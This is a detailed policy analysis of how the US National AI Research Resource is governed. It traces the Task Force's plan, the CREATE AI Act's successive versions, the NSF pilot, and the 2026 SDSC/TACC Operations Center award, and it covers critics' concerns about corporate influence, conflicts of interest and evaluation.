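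GovAI reasoned that more computing power tends to produce more capable models, and that it is hard to predict how people will use a general model. Computing power is a crude guide to danger, since a small model for designing toxic chemicals could be more dangerous than a large model for forecasting the weather. GovAI partly acknowledged this by suggesting stricter rules for fields such as health care and different thresholds for different kinds of system. But computing power has the advantage that the NAIRR would know how much each project had requested before the work began.

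The Task Force adopted part of this idea. It wanted larger requests to meet a higher standard, and the draft bill calls for more scrutiny depending on the value or type of resources requested. However, the extra information it listed for large requests mostly covered the research plan, funding and computing needs. It didn't require outside audits or set an amount of computing that would trigger a fuller ethics review.

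The Task Force had sought advice on this subject in April 2022, when it heard from five experts on responsible review, including Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University. Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Mihir Kshirsagar had earlier responded jointly to the first request for information, from OSTP and NSF (2021). The American Civil Liberties Union also responded to that request.

### Company influence

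The broadest published objection, from the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, was to the NAIRR itself. They argued that any large shared system would have to rent its infrastructure from the big technology companies for years to come, so public money would strengthen the companies whose power the project was supposed to counter and make them harder to regulate. They asked the Task Force to recommend a pause and consider other uses for the money, such as scholarships, research on the social effects of AI and public consultation. They also wanted NSF to stop companies from jointly funding its AI research institutes.

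The Task Force rejected the call for a pause, but it planned to use university and government computing centers as well as commercial clouds. Such centers already existed, so the two institutes were too pessimistic in saying there was no plausible alternative to the big companies' platforms. Their concern still applies to a large part of the plan. The operator was to negotiate discounted cloud contracts for the NAIRR's launch, and companies could contribute tools, data or computing in exchange for access to its resources.

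Criticism continued after the final report. In April 2024, Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* featured Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, who had signed the 2021 submission. She was skeptical of the program's goals, and Marketplace summarized critics' concern as taxpayers' money going to big technology companies.

EPIC objected more directly to the governance model. In its response to OSTP and NSF, it called the plan for an operator outside government "troubling" and warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the bodies meant to oversee it. It wanted the government to build its own capacity for oversight and careful development. It also asked for bans on certain applications and for performance measures developed through an open process free of industry control.

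The final plan met some of these requests. The operator stayed outside government, but replacing the board of governors gave federal officials control of strategy and removed the seats planned for companies. The Task Force replaced the board to avoid conflicting instructions, not to answer EPIC, but the change still reduced companies' formal power. The performance measures would go out for public comment. The Task Force did not list any banned applications and left the detailed rules on use to the operator.

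The plan also leaves room for conflicts of interest that these submissions did not cover. A cloud company could join the consortium that runs the NAIRR, sell the NAIRR computing time and have an employee on the Technology Advisory Board, which would help vet new capabilities. A university could likewise help run the NAIRR while supplying it with a supercomputer. The Task Force said the boards should take care over conflicts of interest, but it didn't write rules on disclosure or on when board members should step aside. It also didn't bar members of the operator from becoming providers.

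Federal officials would make the final choice of providers, which reduces the risk of conflicts of interest, and NSF could add rules on such conflicts to the operator's award. But the operator would help draft the funding calls, help manage the reviews and monitor the winners, so a member with a stake in the outcome could influence the process before and after the committee's decision.

Public disclosure would make such conflicts easier to spot. Consumer Reports, a consumer advocacy organization, asked for the NAIRR to disclose all its research, partnerships and stakeholders. The project registry would cover the research, and the operator's annual reports would describe what providers contributed. The draft bill is weaker on this point because it requires a public summary of only the categories of organizations that supply resources, not their names.

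## How much of the structure has been put into practice?

By December 2026, NSF was running the NAIRR with a Steering Committee, a program office and a newly chosen operator. These roles take their names from the Task Force's plan, but NSF has more control than the Task Force intended. The Steering Committee mainly gives advice, and the published structure has no science, technology or ethics boards. Congress does not appear to have authorized the NAIRR in law, although a House committee approved a bill to do so in June.

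| | Task Force plan | CREATE AI Act, House committee version of June 2026 | NAIRR Pilot | NAIRR Operations Center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | NSF | NSF's director | NSF | NSF |
| Direction | Interagency Steering Committee | NSF's director, in coordination with the interagency committee on AI | Program office with staff from several agencies; Steering Committee advises | NSF, with input from the Steering Committee's agencies |
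| Operator | Non-government organization | Non-government organization, if NSF wants one | Several teams with grants or cooperative agreements | San Diego Supercomputer Center, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center |
| Advice | Three expert boards and a User Committee | No boards | A user group | An elected User Forum; NSF may add a board |
| Evaluation | External evaluator | Operator's own annual reports | No evaluator in the published structure | Operator's measures and an NSF review after two years; NSF may add an evaluator |
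| Legal basis | A new law | Would be a new law | Executive Order 14110 until January 2025; NSF's general powers | NSF's general powers |
| Money | $2.6 billion over six years | No sum | Contributions from agencies and companies | $35 million over five years |

### The CREATE AI Act

The bill's full name is the Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence Act. Senator Martin Heinrich and three colleagues introduced it as S. 2714 in July 2023. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer introduced the current House bill, H.R. 2385, in March 2025. The bill's governance provisions have changed in every major version.

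| | Senate, July 2023 | Senate, December 2024 | House, March 2025 | House committee, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering subcommittee | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Program Management Office | At least three full-time staff | No minimum staff | At least three full-time staff | No |
| Outside operator | Required | Required | Required | Optional |
| Advisory committees | Required | Optional | Required | No |
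| Outside evaluator | Required | Required | Required | No |

The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2024) began with a body much like the Task Force's Steering Committee. This "steering subcommittee" would sit inside the existing interagency committee on AI and have most of the same powers, including a say in choosing the operator. The OSTP director would chair it, instead of the NAIIO director, and would pick its members from the interagency committee.

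This chair would have more power than the one in the Task Force's plan. The OSTP director would review the subcommittee's membership at least once a year, instead of every three years, and could remove members. An agency that disagreed with the White House could lose its seat quickly. The chair would still receive the subcommittee's annual report.

Senators removed the subcommittee from the version that went to the full Senate in December 2024. They gave most of its powers to the Program Management Office, which would consult other agencies on the budget and funding for resources. That would have made responsibility for the NAIRR much clearer, but the other agencies would have lost their share of control. The annual report would also have gone to two congressional committees, giving Congress a regular occasion to question NSF.

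All the versions before 2026 covered what to do about a failing operator, which the Task Force had left open. The Program Management Office would assess the operator at least once a year and, if its work was unsatisfactory, end the agreement and choose another organization.

The House Science Committee approved the measure in September 2024 (Axios, 2024), but neither chamber passed it before that Congress ended. Obernolte and Beyer reintroduced it as the *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). Their new version restored the steering subcommittee, let the NAIRR accept cash, services and property from the private sector, and left out the Senate bill's goal of improving access for groups underrepresented in science and technology. The Computing Research Association's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) noted that the bill faced new challenges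 under the Trump administration.

Obernolte replaced the bill's whole text in June 2026. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) has no steering subcommittee, Program Management Office, advisory committees or outside evaluator. NSF's director would oversee the NAIRR and "may" choose an outside operator, but wouldn't have to. The committee considerably understates these changes in its record of the session, where it calls them "conforming and technical changes".

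The new text would also require NSF's director to establish the NAIRR only after deciding that the pilot had succeeded, and it sets no deadline for that decision. Earlier versions gave NSF one year from the bill's passage to establish the NAIRR.

By then, the Task Force's four proposed advisory bodies were no longer treated as distinct. The 2025 House bill required advisory committees with members from government, companies, universities and public interest groups, but didn't specify the number of committees or their subjects. It kept the exemption from the Federal Advisory Committee Act that the Task Force had proposed in its draft bill.

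Without the committees, the 2026 version has few provisions for handling disputed research. The 2025 bill required a process for reviewing applications and auditing research on grounds such as privacy, ethics and safety, which the 2026 version drops. The 2026 version still requires NSF to review the NAIRR's resources for such concerns "pursuant to section 5603", but that section covers only eligibility, open-source guidelines, fees and research security.

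A short law would let NSF keep the arrangements it has already made and change them as the technology changes, without going back to Congress. But a future director could use the same freedom to abolish the program office or do without an outside operator.

The committee approved the bill 29 to 0 on June 25, 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) quoted Obernolte's concern that, as computing needs grow, advanced AI research might happen only behind closed doors at large companies. LegiScan's *US HB2385* listed no further action on the bill as of early September. Later that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was one on electricity costs.

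Representative Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, hoped the House would take up the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, her office said. If it doesn't become law by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The NAIRR could also become law through a broader AI bill that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan are leading work on. But that bill would override many state AI laws, so it would tie the NAIRR proposal, which has unanimous committee support, to a much more controversial one.

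The CREATE AI Act would not fund the NAIRR by itself. Neither the 2025 House bill nor the 2026 substitute authorizes a sum for it, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money. By contrast, a bill the committee approved on the same day authorizes $20 million a year for the federal center that works on AI standards and security.

### The NAIIO's role

The NAIIO has largely dropped out of the NAIRR's governance. The first version of the CREATE AI Act made the OSTP director chair of the steering body, and the 2026 version has no steering body. NSF did not mention the NAIIO in its call for an operator, and the office has no role in the pilot's published structure. It is unclear how active the NAIIO has been since 2025.

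A White House chair could have stepped in when NSF and another agency disagreed. The pilot's description of its Steering Committee doesn't name a chair, so it isn't clear who would step in now.

### The NAIRR Pilot

President Biden called for the pilot in his October 2023 executive order on AI (EO 14110), and NSF launched it in January 2024. By September 2025, 14 other federal agencies and 28 non-government partners had joined, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025).

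The NAIRR Pilot says its structure follows the Task Force's recommendations. Its Steering Committee has a representative from each agency that contributes resources. The committee names the members of the Pilot Program Management Office, advises the office and reviews its work. The office recruits partners, funds the teams that run the pilot, and writes the policies on partners and researcher access.

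This committee is weaker than the one the Task Force proposed, which would have approved the budget and selected the operator and the providers. The current committee's influence comes mostly from choosing people for the program office. Its membership rule partly solves a problem in the original plan, which let an agency help direct the NAIRR without paying for any of it. But the rule also denies a seat to an agency that has nothing to contribute, even if its researchers need the NAIRR.

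Three working groups share the operator's job. One manages requests for computing time and other resources, one runs the website, and one helps users. This let NSF start quickly by building on teams and systems it already funded. But no single organization was responsible for the whole service, which is the main thing the Operations Center is supposed to change.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The immediate effect was small because the pilot kept running, but NSF no longer had the backing of a presidential order. Nextgov's *New bill would codify an AI resource piloted under Biden* (2025) reported that Obernolte and Beyer's bill would let the NAIRR continue despite the repeal. FedScoop wrote soon afterward that the work needed legislation to continue.

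NSF has continued without Biden's executive order, using its ordinary power to make awards. It now cites *America's AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration's July 2025 strategy, as recommending the Operations Center. A later administration could drop that strategy as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order. The pilot's website still cited the old order in early 2026, and that June the House committee used it to define which pilot NSF's director would have to judge.

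### The Operations Center

NSF opened the competition for an operator in September 2025 and accepted proposals until February 4, 2026. On September 1, 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC) at the University of California, San Diego, announced that it had won and would run the NAIRR Operations Center (NAIRR-OC) with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) at the University of Texas at Austin. SDSC's announcement, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), puts the award at $35 million over five years, the most that NSF had offered.

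The award is a cooperative agreement, a type of federal funding in which the agency stays closely involved in the work. The program office, housed in NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, oversees the operator. NSF said the agencies on the Steering Committee "can provide input into the strategic direction", whereas the Task Force wanted them to set it.

NSF also described its usual process for choosing the winner. Outside experts review the proposals, and a program officer makes a recommendation to a division director. If the director agrees, NSF's grants staff make the award. The Task Force had wanted the Steering Committee to approve the choice, but the committee has no formal role in this process.

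NSF's selection criteria filled some gaps in the Task Force's list. NSF asked for technical expertise in AI infrastructure, experience with data and security, and a clear budget, but not for the diversity plan the Task Force had wanted.

The Task Force would have accepted a consortium to run the system, but NSF wanted nearly all the leaders to come from a single institution. It would allow a second institution if the first lacked some of the necessary skills. Concentrating leadership this way should make it easier to tell who is responsible for a problem. It also rules out a broad consortium in which several companies might have helped run the system.

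The operator is less separate from its host than the Task Force may have intended. Frank Würthwein directs both SDSC and the Operations Center. NSF requires the center's director to spend more than half of their time on the NAIRR, so they can hold another job. This rule only narrowly meets the Task Force's standard of a workforce whose main job is the NAIRR.

### The operator's money and duties

The award comes to $7 million a year, about an eighth of what the Task Force proposed for the operator, but the two sums don't pay for the same work.

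| Task | Task Force's operator | NAIRR-OC |
|---|---|---|
| User portal | Builds and runs it | Builds and runs it, replacing the pilot's site within a year |
| Allocating resources | Designs the process and runs peer review | Works with the pilot's teams at first; proposes a plan within a year |
| User support | Provides it | Provides outreach; proposes a plan for taking on the pilot's other support work |
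| Data | Connects data providers and supports data work | Connects existing data services; does not initially build or fund repositories |
| Choosing providers | Helps write funding calls and manage reviews | Cannot use the award to run these competitions |
| Advisory boards | Sets up and supports four | Sets up a User Forum |

Other awards still pay for the pilot's operating teams, which explains part of the difference. But even the shared duties have much less funding. The Task Force budgeted $15 million in a normal year for running the portal, connecting resources and working on data, more than double the center's entire annual funding. If the center takes over allocations and user support under the same award, it will have even less money for each duty. NSF has left open a larger role for the center in a future phase, if funds are available.

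The bigger gap is in funding for resources. The Task Force wanted $375 million a year for resource providers, but the Operations Center's award includes no money for them, so researchers will continue to depend on what agencies and companies choose to contribute.

The User Forum is the only advisory body that NSF requires the operator to create. The operator designs its initial structure, but users elect the chair and board. This gives users more independence than the Task Force's User Committee would have, because the operator would have chosen that committee's members. But the forum's job is to give feedback on operations and users' needs, so it is a poor substitute for a board that could question the ethics of a project.

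Companies that contribute resources organize their own forum. NSF and the operator attend it, and the companies can give them feedback. The companies' technical staff are also directly involved in allocating the resources their employers supply. This is reasonable when a company is donating its services, but it gives corporate partners some influence even without seats on the Steering Committee.

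Two members of the Task Force, Michael Norman of UC San Diego and Dan Stanzione, TACC's executive director, came from the institutions that now run the NAIRR. Neither is on the Operations Center's five-person leadership team, which has four people from SDSC and one from TACC.

Both institutions also run computing systems for researchers around the country. TACC leads NSF's Leadership-Class Computing Facility, which Stanzione expects to supply computing that NAIRR users will need. NSF has limited the operator's opportunity to favor its own machines by barring it from using the award to buy or run computers for research projects, or to hold competitions that select and fund providers. If the operator later takes over the allocation of computing time, it will have more influence over which machines researchers use.

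In its solicitation, NSF gives a general assurance that proposal reviewers will have no conflicts of interest, but it sets no specific rule for an operator that also supplies resources. NSF could add such a rule to the cooperative agreement it planned to negotiate with the winner.

### Evaluation

The Task Force wanted an outside evaluator from the start, but NSF has made this optional. The operator will develop the performance measures with the program office. NSF suggested counting users, students and the states they come from, and later looking at patents, start-ups and papers at leading AI conferences. NSF "may" also fund a separate evaluator or form an advisory board for the whole NAIRR. If it funds an evaluator, NSF would make the choice itself, which avoids the Task Force's confusion over whether the operator should help choose.

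NSF has a stronger check on the operator through the award. The operator must give NSF a detailed plan three months into the award, or around December 2026, and an updated plan for measuring performance three months later. After two years, NSF will review the center's work and use the results to set its support for the remaining three. A good record could lead to a five-year renewal.

The figures NSF and SDSC have published for the pilot mostly measure activity. When it announced the Operations Center, NSF counted more than 800 research projects since 2024. Bruch cited about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states. The service is clearly in demand, although the Task Force planned for about 150,000 researchers at full capacity. The counts don't measure how much of this research would have gone ahead without the pilot, which the Task Force had wanted an evaluator to estimate.

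This would matter more if the House committee's bill became law. NSF's director would then decide whether the pilot had succeeded, which would determine whether NSF had to establish a permanent NAIRR. The bill sets no criteria for success and doesn't require an independent assessment, so NSF would be judging its own program.
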